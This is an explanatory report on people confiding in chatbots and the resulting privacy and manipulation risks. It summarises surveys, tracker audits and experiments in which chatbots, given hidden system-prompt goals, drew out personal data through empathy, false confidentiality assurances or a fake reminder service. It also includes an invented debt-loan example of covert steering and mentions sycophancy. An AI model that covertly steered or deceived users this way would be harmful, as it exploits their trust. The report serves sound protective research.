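# Manipulation risks when people confide in chatbots and believe the conversation is private

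## Why people confide in chatbots and how that could expose them to manipulation

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to produce plausible replies. Most users want information or help with work, but a sizeable minority also tell chatbots about their debts, illnesses, marriages and moods, and ask what to do. Confidant use means telling a chatbot personal matters in search of support or advice.

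People confide in chatbots partly because no human seems to be listening. But a company runs the chatbot, decides how it should behave and often keeps a copy of what people type, and other companies may pay to reach its users. Knowing a person's secrets would help anyone who wanted to steer that person's choices, and having their trust might help even more. Whether this happens, and to whom, depends on several conditions, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

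### How common confidant use is

Estimates vary considerably with the wording of the question. The lowest come from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* and found that about half use chatbots and one in ten use them for emotional support. Only 4% use them for companionship, according to The Next Web's report of the exact figures. Among adults under 30, one in five say they get emotional support from chatbots (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*).

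A broader question produces a figure nearly three times as high. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), the polling firm YouGov screened just over 4,000 American internet users in May 2026 and found that 27% used AI for emotional or social purposes. Among daily chatbot users, 66% did. Rainie and Husser then gave a long questionnaire to 1,000 of the people who used AI for these purposes. Their survey is the most detailed source on what people who confide in chatbots believe, but it doesn't describe the general public.

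The habit is more common among young people. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported in November that 68% of them had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Some of that advice was presumably about things like homework and phones, so the 68% is best read as an upper limit on the share who confide in AI. The strength of attachment to AI companions also varied widely. Nearly half of the Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. A September survey by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, found that a similar share of young people across 11 countries had an AI companion. Most of those with a companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives, according to *Global study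 finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (Crossmap News, 2026).

The number of people who tell a chatbot things they tell nobody else is harder to estimate. Verasight's *A third have told an AI something they haven't told the people* reports a September 2025 poll in which 32% of Americans had, within the past month, confided something to an AI that they had not told the people close to them. The sample was only 353 people, and not having told someone something is a weaker condition than being unwilling to tell them. Rainie and Husser asked the stronger question, about things people would not tell others, and 39% of their respondents answered yes. Since 27% of American internet users qualified for that survey, this is roughly one American internet user in ten.

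Lonely people may confide more in chatbots once they start, but other people confide in them too. In the Gallup survey, those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, though Gallup could not tell which came first. In Rainie and Husser's sample, 47% of respondents with at most two close relationships told AI things they would not tell other people, compared with 32% of those with six or more. But *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026), a survey of 4,641 people in seven countries, found that higher socioeconomic status was the strongest predictor of using AI for emotional support, and that married people were among the most likely to do so.

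### Why people tell a machine more

Long before language models, psychologists noticed that computers encourage self-disclosure, the revealing of personal information. In 1996 Suzanne Weisband and Sara Kiesler pooled the existing studies and found that people admitted more on a computer form than to an interviewer in the room, especially about sensitive subjects, although the gap had been shrinking over the years.

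One explanation is that people fear being judged by other people. Gale Lucas, Jonathan Gratch and colleagues tested this in "It's only a computer" (2014). Participants went through a health-screening interview with a virtual human, an animated figure on a screen that asked questions and reacted to the answers. The researchers told some participants that a person was operating the figure and others that it ran by itself. Those who believed it ran by itself said they were less afraid to disclose information and tried less hard to make a good impression. They also showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to open up. The figure looked the same to everyone, so these differences came from what participants believed about who was operating it.

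A second explanation is reciprocity, the social norm that one confidence calls for another. Youngme Moon showed in 2000 that this norm applies even when people interact with a desktop computer. Participants answered questions about themselves on a computer, which in one condition displayed a fact about itself before each question. For example, it stated that it was rarely used to its full potential before asking about the person's biggest disappointment in life. People gave fuller and more intimate answers when the computer disclosed something first, and when the questions moved gradually from the trivial to the personal. Experiments at Stanford by Moon's collaborator Clifford Nass found that people were polite to computers while denying that they would ever be. People seem to respond socially to text that resembles a person's, whether or not they believe anyone is there.

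The first explanation depends on the machine not being a person and the second on people treating it like one, but later work suggests that the two effects add up. In 2017 Lucas and colleagues compared what soldiers back from Afghanistan reported about symptoms of post-traumatic stress on an official health form, on an anonymous version of the form, and to a virtual human. The soldiers reported the most to the virtual human, even though answers on the anonymous form would also stay off their military record. The researchers attributed the difference to rapport. A second, larger sample showed a difference in the same direction, but it fell just short of statistical significance. For a study published in 2024, Zhiping Zhang and colleagues read real ChatGPT conversations and interviewed 19 users, and concluded that human-like exchanges encouraged more sensitive disclosures. Nineteen interviews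 cannot establish cause, but a later randomised trial, which assigned people to conditions by chance, tested chatbots built to draw out personal information.

The soldiers also show how the effect can help people, since those who admit to symptoms can get treatment and stigma keeps many from admitting to them. Disclosure to a machine may also do some good in itself. Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner (2018) had 98 people talk to a partner whom they believed to be either a chatbot or a person, and those who talked about their feelings benefited equally in both cases. In Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*, a summary of Rainie and Husser's survey, 51% agreed that talking to AI helps when they are stressed or upset. Only 2% of the sample often felt worse afterwards, and 14% sometimes did. These figures probably make chatbots look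 somewhat better than they are, because they would leave out people who had a bad experience and stopped. Still, many users get something they value and might not have found elsewhere.

### What "private" can mean

A user who calls a conversation with a chatbot private may mean that nobody knows who they are (anonymity), that nobody is judging them, or that nothing they type will reach anyone else (confidentiality). Perceived privacy covers all three beliefs, whether or not they are true.

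Anonymity, freedom from human judgement and privacy do not always go together. The participants in the 2014 experiment were not anonymous, since researchers recorded them in a laboratory, yet those who thought they were talking to a program felt less exposed to judgement. Someone who pays for a chatbot by credit card has given the company their name, but may still be right that no human is judging them during the conversation. People who use a free chatbot without an account may be close to anonymous while the company stores every word.

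Survey answers suggest that people distinguish between feeling safe from judgement and believing that their conversations are private. In Rainie and Husser's sample, 58% never felt judged after talking to AI and another 25% rarely did. Only 31% trusted "completely" or "quite a lot" that their conversations were private and confidential, while 39% trusted this a little or not at all. The wider public is warier, with about seven in ten adults in Gottfried and colleagues' survey expecting AI to make their personal information less secure. Among people who avoid chatbots, worry about data privacy was one of the more common major reasons, while fewer than one in five cited fear of judgement.

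The usual explanation, that people confide because they wrongly think the conversation is confidential, fits only some users. If 39% tell AI things they would tell no one and 31% firmly trust its confidentiality, at least 8% of the sample share such things without that firm trust. The true figure is probably higher, since the 31% are unlikely to all be among the 39%. People who confide without firm trust seem to do so because no human is there to judge them, or because they think the help is worth the risk.

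Among the heaviest users, 47% firmly trusted that their conversations were confidential, compared with 8% of the lightest users, and 53% told AI things they would not tell others, compared with 14%. Trust may lead people to use chatbots more, or use may build trust; a single survey cannot show which. Either way, the people who have disclosed the most are also the least guarded. Some users are also mistaken about the legal protection of what they type.

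### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any attempt to change what someone believes or does, including by open and honest argument. For example, a chatbot that urges a smoker to quit by listing the health risks is persuading. Manipulation is a narrower kind of influence that works by hiding its aim or exploiting a weakness, rather than by giving the person reasons they could assess.

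The "or" in that definition reflects one side of a dispute among philosophers. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in *Online Manipulation* (2019) that manipulation is essentially hidden. On their view, the manipulator gets around a person's capacity to decide, which works only while the person does not see it. Michael Klenk replied in 2022 that manipulation is only sometimes hidden. In a guilt trip, the standard example, the person being manipulated often knows what is going on and gives in anyway. Klenk instead identifies manipulators by their carelessness about whether their influence helps the other person see good reasons.

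The disagreement has practical consequences for chatbots. If manipulation must be covert, a clear notice that a recommendation is paid for removes it, or at least removes the hidden aim. If exploiting a weakness also counts, a chatbot could show that notice and still manipulate a lonely user by playing on their loneliness. The broader definition seems preferable here because people who confide in a chatbot reveal their weaknesses, and a definition that excluded exploiting them would miss much of what people worry about.

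The definition concerns how the influence works, so applying it does not require settling whether a language model can intend anything. It also does not mention harm, so tricking someone into saving for retirement is manipulation even if the person ends up better off.

### From confiding to harm

The best-known early warning came from the AI laboratory DeepMind, about a year before ChatGPT appeared. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) listed 21 risks, including "Creating avenues for exploiting user trust, nudging or manipulation". They warned that people in conversation may reveal thoughts, opinions and emotions that would otherwise be hard to learn, and that others could then use these against them. They traced such dangers partly to training objectives and partly to product design, so the dangers could arise without anyone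 intending harm.

Weidinger and colleagues marked each risk as either "observed" or "anticipated", and they marked this one as anticipated, with further analysis needed to establish how likely it was and under what circumstances. That was a fair description in 2021, when few people had ever confided in a language model. It also leaves the mechanism rather compressed. Spelled out, the route from confiding to harm has five steps:

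1. The user discloses something personal.
2. The information stays available, for the rest of the conversation or in a lasting record.
3. Someone has an aim that influence over the user would serve.
4. The influence works, either because it draws on what the user has revealed or because the user trusts the chatbot.
5. The user ends up worse off than they would have been without it.

Each step needs its own evidence. A company can hold years of intimate conversations without wanting to steer anybody, which may be a privacy problem but is not manipulation. An advertiser may also try to steer people and fail. The steps are still related, because a company that profits from influence also has a reason to keep records and to design a chatbot that people like.

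The fourth step contains two mechanisms. Influence through knowledge is a form of personalisation that uses facts about the user to choose the argument, tone or moment. Influence through trust doesn't need those facts, so it can skip the second step. The chatbot could make the same recommendation to everyone, and it would work because people believe the advice is competent and disinterested. Deleting every stored conversation would therefore weaken influence through knowledge but leave influence through trust largely unchanged.

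Trust of this kind is fairly common. In Rainie and Husser's sample, 47% trusted the information and advice they got from AI completely or quite a lot, compared with 31% who felt that way about confidentiality. A user can be sceptical about where the data goes and still take the advice. *사람보다 네가 더 좋아""…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대* (김, 2026) reported on an August poll of 1,110 young jobseekers in South Korea by a recruitment service. Seventy per cent had confided worries to generative AI, and 76% of those said they had acted on its advice. The poll did not establish whether the advice was good or how often people follow advice from friends.

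In an invented example, Dana's partner has moved out, and she owes $9,000 on two credit cards. Late one evening she tells a chatbot about both and asks how to get through the next few months. Neither topic is unusual. According to Elon University, 41% of the AI users in the survey had explored major financial questions with a chatbot, and 29% had talked about problems in their personal relationships. From what Dana disclosed, a model might reasonably infer that she is now paying the rent alone.

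Those facts stay in the conversation until it ends. If the product has a memory feature, which stores facts about a user and adds them to later conversations, those details may come up again weeks later when she asks about something else.

So far nobody has done anything wrong. Now suppose the operator, the company that sets up the chatbot and decides what it is told to do, earns a fee whenever a user takes out a loan with a particular lender. The operator gives the chatbot a hidden goal of favoring that lender by writing this preference into the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives and Dana does not see.

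If the chatbot uses its knowledge of Dana to influence her, it presents the loan as a clean break, the first decision of her new life, just after she says she cannot face another bill. That pitch would make little sense to a user who had mentioned neither the debts nor the break-up. If the chatbot relies on her trust, it merely says that consolidating her debts with this lender is a sensible option. Dana agrees because it has been patient with her all evening and she assumes it has no stake in the matter. Her belief that nobody else is involved made her more willing to confide in the chatbot, and it now makes her slower to doubt the advice.

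Whether she is harmed depends on what other loans she could have gotten. Suppose the lender charges 24% a year over five years, so she pays about $259 a month and $15,500 in total. If she could have borrowed the same sum from a credit union at 12%, she would have paid about $200 a month and $12,000 in total, so the influence cost her roughly $3,500. If the lender's offer was the best she could get, the influence cost her nothing, although she was still steered by an aim she could not see.

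Whether the chatbot is manipulating Dana depends on the details. If it used the same two facts to suggest a free debt counsellor, and explained why, it would be personalising its advice and persuading her openly. If it disclosed the fee but then told her that people who wait usually end up alone with their bills, it would still be manipulating her on the broader definition, even though it had hidden nothing. Even if the operator wanted nothing from the loan, training might have made the model inclined to agree with users when that is bad for them, which researchers call sycophancy. Such a model might endorse whatever Dana proposed at midnight, including lending money to the partner who had left.

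## A trial of chatbots designed to draw out personal information

Dana told the chatbot about her debts because she wanted help with them, but an operator can also instruct a chatbot to seek more personal information than users volunteer. Researchers at King's College London and the Universitat Politècnica de València tested how well this works. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots that either did or did not have instructions to collect personal details. The trial provides strong evidence about disclosure, the first step on the route to harm, but almost none about the other four steps.

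### How the trial worked

The researchers combined four styles of instruction with three language models, which made twelve chatbots with 40 to 45 participants each. The models were Mistral 7B and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, all free to download. Within each model, only the system prompt differed between styles:

- The benign chatbot had ordinary instructions to hold a conversation and served as the comparison.
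- The direct chatbot openly asked for personal information in every exchange.
- The user-benefit chatbot first answered the user's question or did what the user wanted, and then asked for personal information.
- The reciprocal chatbot also helped first and asked afterwards, but it added empathy and emotional support. It validated the user's feelings, told short stories about other people's similar experiences, avoided judgement and gave assurances of confidentiality.

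Zhan and colleagues call the last three "malicious", referring to the operator's purpose rather than the tone of the conversation. The user-benefit style relies on people's willingness to trade privacy for something useful, and the reciprocal style on the norm of reciprocity that Moon had tested with desktop computers. The researchers correctly predicted that the reciprocal chatbots would seem the least risky, but they were wrong to predict that the user-benefit ones would collect the most personal information.

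Participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies, and earned $4 for about 20 minutes. They knew only that the study concerned their experience of talking to a chatbot. The researchers explained the real purpose afterwards and let anyone withdraw their data. People could talk about whatever they liked, and they had a few example openings. A program then counted the personal details in each conversation, using 103 categories that ranged from names to credit card numbers. Its results closely matched those of a researcher who checked a sample of 60 conversations by hand, using the same method.

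### People mostly answered when asked

All three malicious styles collected far more personal information than the benign one, whose counts clustered around zero. But in 85% of their conversations, the benign chatbots seldom asked for anything personal, so the trial mainly compares chatbots that ask for such information with chatbots that rarely do. The direct style used no special technique and still collected as much as any other. Some users thought it asked for too much and answered anyway. The direct style's result therefore has less to do with clever manipulation than with how readily people answer a chatbot's questions.

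The researchers also tested whether a web form would draw out personal information as well as the chatbots did. They offered 50 new participants an optional form before a promised chat, saying that the answers would make the chat more personal. Only 12 people (24%) entered anything, and the three who completed every field all gave false details. In the two chatbot groups that the researchers chose for comparison, 39 of 40 people and 40 of 43 disclosed something, which is the basis for the paper's figure of over 90%.

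The comparison somewhat overstates the chatbots' advantage over the form. The 90% covers 83 people, not everyone who used a malicious chatbot, because the researchers picked the two groups that had disclosed the most, both of which used the largest model. The form group joined separately and saw a button for continuing without giving any data, which the chatbots did not have. Letting slip one hobby in a conversation is also easier than deciding to fill in a form. Another comparison in the paper, 6% against more than 80%, means little because the first figure is the share of people who completed the whole form and the second is the average share of a chatbot's questions that people answered.

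Even so, these differences probably don't fully explain a gap between 24% and over 90%, and the answers also differed in kind. The form's open question drew three replies, all as minor as a liking for country music or travel. One participant who asked a reciprocal chatbot for honeymoon ideas also told it that the couple had met at 16 and slowly become more than friends, and that the participant's mother still opposed the marriage. A form's designer would not have thought to ask about the mother, and someone looking for a weakness could do much more with a family quarrel than with a date of birth.

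### Less information, but more of it true

The paper's abstract describes the social strategies as the most effective. The counts seem to contradict this, since the direct and user-benefit chatbots both collected significantly more personal information than the reciprocal ones, but the other measures explain the abstract's conclusion.

| Style | Personal details collected | Perceived privacy risk | Trust | Verified cases of false details (40 in all) |
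|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Fewest, mostly near zero | Lower than direct and user-benefit | Higher than direct and user-benefit | 3 |
| Direct | Most, level with user-benefit | Higher than benign and reciprocal | Lower than benign and reciprocal | 16 |
| User-benefit | Most, level with direct | Higher than benign and reciprocal | Lower than benign | 17 |
| Reciprocal | More than benign, fewer than the other two | Lowest of the three malicious styles | No significant difference from benign | 4 |

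People who talked to the direct and user-benefit chatbots found the questions excessive and less relevant, and many protected themselves. One gave a first name but added that it was fictitious for safety reasons. Others gave an age range or said they came from "a small city". Participants who talked to the reciprocal chatbots were no more likely to report giving false details than those who talked to the benign ones.

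The researchers could check participants' reports of lying because Prolific already held basic facts about each person. They drew a random sample of people who had admitted to giving false details and found 41 whose answers they could verify, 40 of whom had given false details. The last column of the table shows which chatbots those 40 had talked to. It does not give the rate of lying in each group, and the benign chatbots' number is low partly because people told them little. This explanation fits the reciprocal chatbots less well, because they asked for personal information about as often as the other two malicious styles.

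Which style is most effective depends on what the operator wants. Someone compiling rough profiles of thousands of strangers might prefer the direct chatbot and accept its errors. Someone who wants to influence a particular person needs accurate facts about them and needs them not to be suspicious, because that influence depends on knowledge and trust. For that purpose the researchers' verdict seems right, but they did not fully measure the trade-off behind it. They verified the answers of only 61 people (including 20 who said they had been truthful), too few to estimate how many true details each style collected. With about 125 people per style, the trial could also have missed a small difference in trust between the reciprocal and benign chatbots.

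In the Euronews article *‘Malicious’ AI chatbots want to trick people into revealing private information*, Desmarais (2025) incorrectly reported that chatbots using empathy or emotional support had extracted the most information. In the trial, these chatbots extracted the least of the three malicious styles.

According to the university's own publicity, *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (King's College London, 2025), malicious chatbots can influence users to reveal up to 12.5 times more personal information. That figure appears in neither the text of the paper nor the slides that Zhan and colleagues showed at the conference. The paper charts the distribution of counts in each group, with the benign group bunched near zero. The figure is presumably the ratio between one of the malicious groups and the benign group, and dividing by a number near zero makes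 a modest amount look enormous. For instance, if the average benign conversation contained 0.4 personal details, 12.5 times as many would be five. The ratio would also mostly reflect that one chatbot asked for personal details and the other did not.

### How far the trial applies to people who confide

Each participant had completed at least 500 tasks on Prolific, with an approval rate of 98% or more. They were used to answering researchers' questions and may have assumed that a university would look after their data, so they could have been unusually forthcoming. On the other hand, they took part to earn $4 and had no particular trouble to talk about. They most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, followed by gender, nationality and job title. They disclosed health conditions and income less often.

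Unlike the trial's participants, someone who confides in a chatbot doesn't need to be drawn out. Dana mentioned her debts and her break-up unprompted. A single short chat with a stranger's chatbot is also a poor model of months spent with a familiar one. But the trial does show how follow-up questions could get more information from her. A reciprocal chatbot might sympathise about the rent, mention that many people find the first month hardest, and ask what she earns. Judging by the trial, she would probably answer truthfully.

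The models date from 2023 and 2024, and better ones would probably be more effective at drawing out personal information. The larger Llama model collected significantly more than either small model without seeming riskier or less trustworthy, although people noticed that it asked for too much, sometimes with several questions at once. Mistral 7B tended to ask for personal details in the first two or three turns and then stop. Newer models follow instructions more reliably. They may also refuse such instructions more often, but the safeguards in all three models did not prevent the trial. Zhan and colleagues also tested the same instructions on GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, using invented conversations, and found that it responded similarly.

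The trial also cannot separate the effects of empathy, shared stories, acceptance and assurances of confidentiality, because the reciprocal style combined them all. The effect of promising confidentiality is therefore unknown. Participants' comments offer some hints about the other parts. A few found the stories about other people inauthentic or unnecessary, and one told the chatbot that it had no need for the information because it was "just an AI". None complained about the supportive atmosphere. Knowing which part has an effect matters because a false promise of confidentiality is deception, whereas developers build empathy into ordinary chatbots because users like it. A warm chatbot could therefore draw out secrets even if its operator never set out to collect them.

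Finally, the researchers measured what people disclosed, and nobody then used the information against them. Whether a chatbot can change people's decisions is a separate question, which experiments that give chatbots hidden goals test more directly.

### Chatbots that adapt and aim for something specific

Unlike the chatbots in the London trial, which kept to one style and took whatever details came up, a system built by a team at Tsinghua University in Beijing sought a particular kind of information and changed its approach along the way. In *Power of Words*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) recruited 84 people in China, mostly university students, who each held nine conversations about study, work or everyday life. As a conversation went on, the system estimated how willing the user was to open up, chose one of four ways of encouraging disclosure, and reworded replies that might seem intrusive.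 Some of these approaches involved deception that was apparent to the operator but not to the user.

In one conversation, a student asked for help managing time before exams and admitted being distracted by an online game. The chatbot offered to set up personalised reminders and said it would need a phone number. The student gave one, and the chatbot said the reminders were ready, but no reminder service existed. Another participant refused to give a work password because company policy forbade it. The pretext was about as plausible in both cases, so having a firm rule before being asked may help.

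The adaptive version obtained the kind of information it was designed to draw out in 73% of conversations. Versions that used a single approach succeeded in 46% to 63%. The baseline also had the hidden goal and the rewording but lacked the four approaches. Zhang and colleagues give two figures for it, 20.2% and 32.7%, without reconciling them. They calculate their headline increase of 205% by comparing the manipulative versions' average of 61.7% with the lower figure. Using the higher figure, the increase would be 89%.

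The experiment was also small. It tested seven versions of the chatbot with two kinds of goal (one specific, the other any personal information), so each of the fourteen combinations had about six people. The 73% comes from roughly six people who each held nine conversations, and repeating the experiment could easily produce a rather different number.

Its most worrying result is that the system got authenticating information, the kind that can prove who someone is, in 44% of conversations when it aimed for it, and in none when it had no specific target. This information is much more sensitive than the ages and hobbies disclosed in the earlier trial. But the team did not check whether the answers were true, so a made-up phone number would have counted as a success. Participants said afterwards that they had given genuine information, but the false names given in the London trial are a reason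 for caution.

Adapting its approach did not make people noticeably warier of the chatbot. When it sought specific information, the adaptive chatbot scored no worse than the baseline on trust, usability or satisfaction. When any personal information would do, it scored significantly better on all three. Participants often took its questions as a sign of competence, and one believed it wanted more information so it could help more. Another found it hard to refuse because it seemed so enthusiastic. Conversations about everyday life, which most resemble confiding in a chatbot, were the hardest to steer toward specific information, perhaps because requests for financial or identity details fit less naturally into them.

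### What users notice about empathy

For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 Americans in the summer of 2025. All 21 listed therapy or companionship among their uses for chatbots, and all had at some point found a chatbot empathic. The recruitment notice did not mention privacy, to avoid attracting people who were especially worried about it. This sample comes closer to people who already confide in chatbots than those in the two experiments, neither of which recruited participants on that basis.

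Almost all of them said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathic, including details about grief and trauma. One had talked at length to a chatbot about her father's death, and felt understood when it recalled earlier conversations and said her feelings made sense. Yet almost all also regarded the empathy as simulated, and most thought a chatbot could not feel what they felt or truly care about them. They valued it for grasping their situation, responding kindly and giving useful advice, none of which required them to mistake it for a person. Some found it easier to confide in a chatbot because it had no real feelings, so there was nobody to be embarrassed in front of. Others thought a chatbot that seemed robotic was not worth confiding in.

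A few participants took a chatbot's warmth as a sign of privacy. One assumed that the makers of a chatbot built for empathy would prioritize the security of users' data, and said this would make sharing personal details more likely. The reciprocal chatbots in the London trial explicitly assured users of confidentiality, but an empathic manner alone seems able to suggest it to some users. Most interviewees took no steps to protect themselves. A few only typed, because they thought it was too easy to get carried away when speaking.

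Cao and colleagues interviewed only people who had found a chatbot empathic, and relied on their own accounts of their behaviour. The interviews therefore cannot show how much more people disclose or how common the effect is. They are more useful for explaining why the reciprocal style might work on people who know they are talking to a program.

Some users, however, grew suspicious when a chatbot failed at a task and then offered sympathy instead of a solution. One said it felt manipulative when a chatbot responded to their irritation but skipped over the problem they had raised. Another felt that the chatbot was trying to manage their reaction, and said this would make them less open. These users were suspicious of empathy in place of help, but the reciprocal chatbots were instructed to help first. This kind of suspicion would protect people much better from a clumsy chatbot than from a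 competent one with a hidden goal.

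## What happens to the things people tell a chatbot

Nobody can use a secret against the person who confided it unless the information stays available somewhere. The evidence that it does is fairly good, because researchers can observe data leaving a browser and ask users to donate their records. Studies of leaked and stored conversations show who could use what people confide, but none has found anyone using it to manipulate a user.

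### What users assume

Some people who discuss their mental health with a chatbot believe the law protects the conversation. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 Americans who used general chatbots such as ChatGPT for this purpose at least once a month. Seven thought health privacy rules such as HIPAA, the main American law on medical records, applied. One had signed confidentiality papers with her therapists and assumed the terms she accepted for ChatGPT protected her in the same way. HIPAA covers certain healthcare providers and the businesses that work for them, and most chatbot companies are neither. Seventeen of the 21 had only a vague idea of how their data might be stored or used, and 13 never read privacy policies.

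Thirteen participants, a majority, worried that employers, insurers or others might get hold of their conversations, and ten took precautions. One woman in her sixties or seventies asked the chatbot to treat her problems as those of a character in a book. Of the eleven who took no precautions, five thought there was no point in trying.

Kwesi and colleagues also noticed that some participants considered emotional disclosures less risky than financial details. One man told a chatbot about worries over his weight that he didn't want to burden his wife with, and he thought anyone who broke into his data would be disappointed. He was more concerned about his credit card or his children's school. That ranking is sensible if the danger is theft, but the order may be reversed if the danger is manipulation, because a person can't replace an insecurity the way a bank can replace a card number.

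Companies sell companion apps as a friend, partner or character to form a relationship with, and users seem to see that character as separate from the company. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users in early 2025, most of whom mainly used Replika. They were very open with their companions, and one found it easier to tell things to Replika than to friends because it was "just a bot". Many were more guarded towards the company and held back some information, although they often felt uncertain or powerless about what it did with the rest. The distinction makes sense socially, but anything a user types to the companion goes to the company.

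Both sets of interviews are too small to show how common these beliefs are, but they suggest that users think mainly about the chatbot, its owner, hackers and perhaps an employer. Few would think of the advertising and analytics companies whose software runs on the same page.

### How a chat page passes conversations to other companies

Most commercial websites load small programs, called scripts, from other companies. The scripts count visitors, measure whether advertisements worked and record which pages people look at. On a shop's website, a script might report that someone viewed a page titled "Men's Running Shoes". Many chatbot sites use the same scripts, but on these sites a page's title may describe what a user has just confided.

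*Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) checked what these scripts collected on 42 chatbot sites in May 2026, 25 of them general and 17 specialised in education, health or law. The researchers opened free accounts and used each site by hand, in a browser that recorded everything it sent out. On the general sites, they asked about the weather in a city and then, in a new conversation, for a dentist in a particular neighbourhood. On the health sites, one message described anxiety and an interest in medication. They then searched the outgoing traffic for their messages, the titles the sites gave the conversations, and the email addresses they had signed up with.

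Suppose Dana uses a site with one of these scripts. Her conversation could become linked to her name as follows:

1. The page loads a script from an advertising or analytics company. The script's owner recognises her browser by an identification number in a cookie, a small file that the browser keeps.
2. Dana creates an account. The script monitors the sign-up form, copies her email address and sends it to its owner along with the number.
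3. She writes about her debts and her break-up. The site automatically gives the conversation a title, such as "Managing debt after a breakup", and makes this the title of the page.
4. She opens another conversation and later comes back to this one. The script treats this as a visit to a new page, reads the title and sends it off with the same number.
5. The script's owner can now match the two records and attach the title to her email address.

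Bekos and colleagues repeated the tests on nine of the general sites to find out how the scripts got their information, using a modified browser that logged what every script read. On eight of them, scripts read the page title with the same standard command they would use on a news site. Meta's script used a slightly different command with the same result. None of this requires a break-in, and the people who built the site may not have intended it.

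The sites also leaked users' exact words in other ways. You.com put the user's message in the page's web address, which advertising scripts routinely report. ZenoChat and Writesonic used a Microsoft tool that lets site owners replay visitors' actions, and it read the message from the text box. All nine sites leaked a conversation title or message when the user opened an earlier conversation, and six did so as soon as the user sent a message. Writesonic also sent the title to Google when the user deleted the conversation.

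| What the sites sent to tracking companies | General chatbots (25) | Education, health and law (17) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation titles | 13 | 8 |
| Users' exact words | 4 | 5 |
| Titles, and also the user's email address | 11 | 8 |
| Titles and email address to the same company | 8 | 7 |

In total, 21 sites leaked conversation titles, and nine of those also leaked verbatim prompts. These totals count one service, iAsk, twice because its study tool and companion mode are listed separately. Counting it once gives totals of 20 and eight.

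A company that receives both a title and an email address cannot always connect them. For six of the eight general chatbots in the last row, the researchers found the two in the same request or saw a shared identifier. For the other two, the company would have had to use less certain evidence, such as the user's internet address. Some sites also scrambled the email address into a code before sending it, but this gives limited protection. The same address always produces the same code, so a company that already has the address can calculate the code and look for a match.

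Google and Meta each received conversation content from eight general chatbots, more than any other company. Both earn most of their money from advertising, so they have an interest in what people want and worry about. But Bekos and colleagues could only observe data leaving the browser, so they could not see whether Google or Meta kept the titles, linked them to anyone or used them to choose an advertisement. A chatbot company that sells its own advertising would not need a leak, because it already has its users' conversations.

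### How much this matters for people who confide

The audit's most reassuring result, which gets little attention in the paper, is that six of the seven health services leaked neither conversation titles nor messages in these tests. Nearly all seven offered some kind of emotional support, and the six included the therapy chatbots Abby and Earkick. The exception was iAsk's companion mode, which sent Google users' exact words and their email addresses in plain text. The health sites as a group did contact trackers. The legal sites did worse. AI Lawyer sent the conversation title and the user's email address in the same request to both Meta and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

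Most people who confide in a chatbot use one of the large general ones. Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI are not in the list of leaks, but the researchers counted only transfers to other companies, so their results don't cover what Google does with conversations in Gemini or what Meta does with those in Meta AI. ChatGPT leaked conversation titles to Meta and email addresses to Google, so the researchers saw neither company receive both. OpenAI and xAI have since removed the trackers responsible from ChatGPT and Grok. TheLawGPT changed its settings after the researchers contacted it. On Character.AI and PolyBuzz, where people talk to fictional characters, the title was just the character's name, so a tracker could learn which character a user was talking to but not what the user had said.

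A title also contains much less than a conversation, and one like "Dentist recommendations" reveals very little. But a title that mentions a miscarriage or an affair may reveal what the user most wanted to hide. The audit used only a handful of harmless test messages, so it cannot show how often real titles are that revealing.

The researchers tested only free accounts, on websites, from one location in the eastern United States, and they accepted every cookie. Someone who pays, uses a phone app or declines cookies might get a different result. Several of the leaking sites had privacy policies promising not to sell or share data for targeted advertising, so even a user who read the policy carefully could have been misled. Bekos and colleagues think the companies may not have fully understood what the scripts collect. That seems plausible, because the scripts are ordinary and some companies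 removed them quickly.

A second study, *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* by Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, covers some of these gaps. It was led from IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid, and examined nine prominent services, including the Android apps that eight of them offer. Every service used at least one outside advertising or tracking company. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight apps passed on conversation URLs, titles, messages or screenshots, often with an identifier that could be traced to a user. Some trackers started only after the user accepted non-essential cookies, so declining them prevents some tracking.

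### Conversations that anyone can open

Oliveira and colleagues found that several services let anyone with a conversation's web address open the page without signing in. On those services, a tracking company that received the address could have read the entire conversation. This is a much more serious exposure than a leaked title, although the address may look less sensitive because it is usually a string of random characters. A user would have little chance of noticing the exposure. Whether any tracking company opened such a page is unknown.

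People also make conversations public themselves, sometimes more widely than they expect. Many chatbots let users create a link for sharing a conversation. In 2023, private conversations with Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, appeared in Google's search results. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) notes that reports later traced this to Bard's sharing feature. For *How People Really Use ChatGPT, According to 47,000 Conversations Shared Online* (2025), Washington Post journalists collected conversations whose users had created sharing links. The Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages, had preserved these conversations, and some were deeply intimate. Users who only meant to send a link to a friend probably didn't intend to share the conversation with an archive.

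### Staff, police and courts

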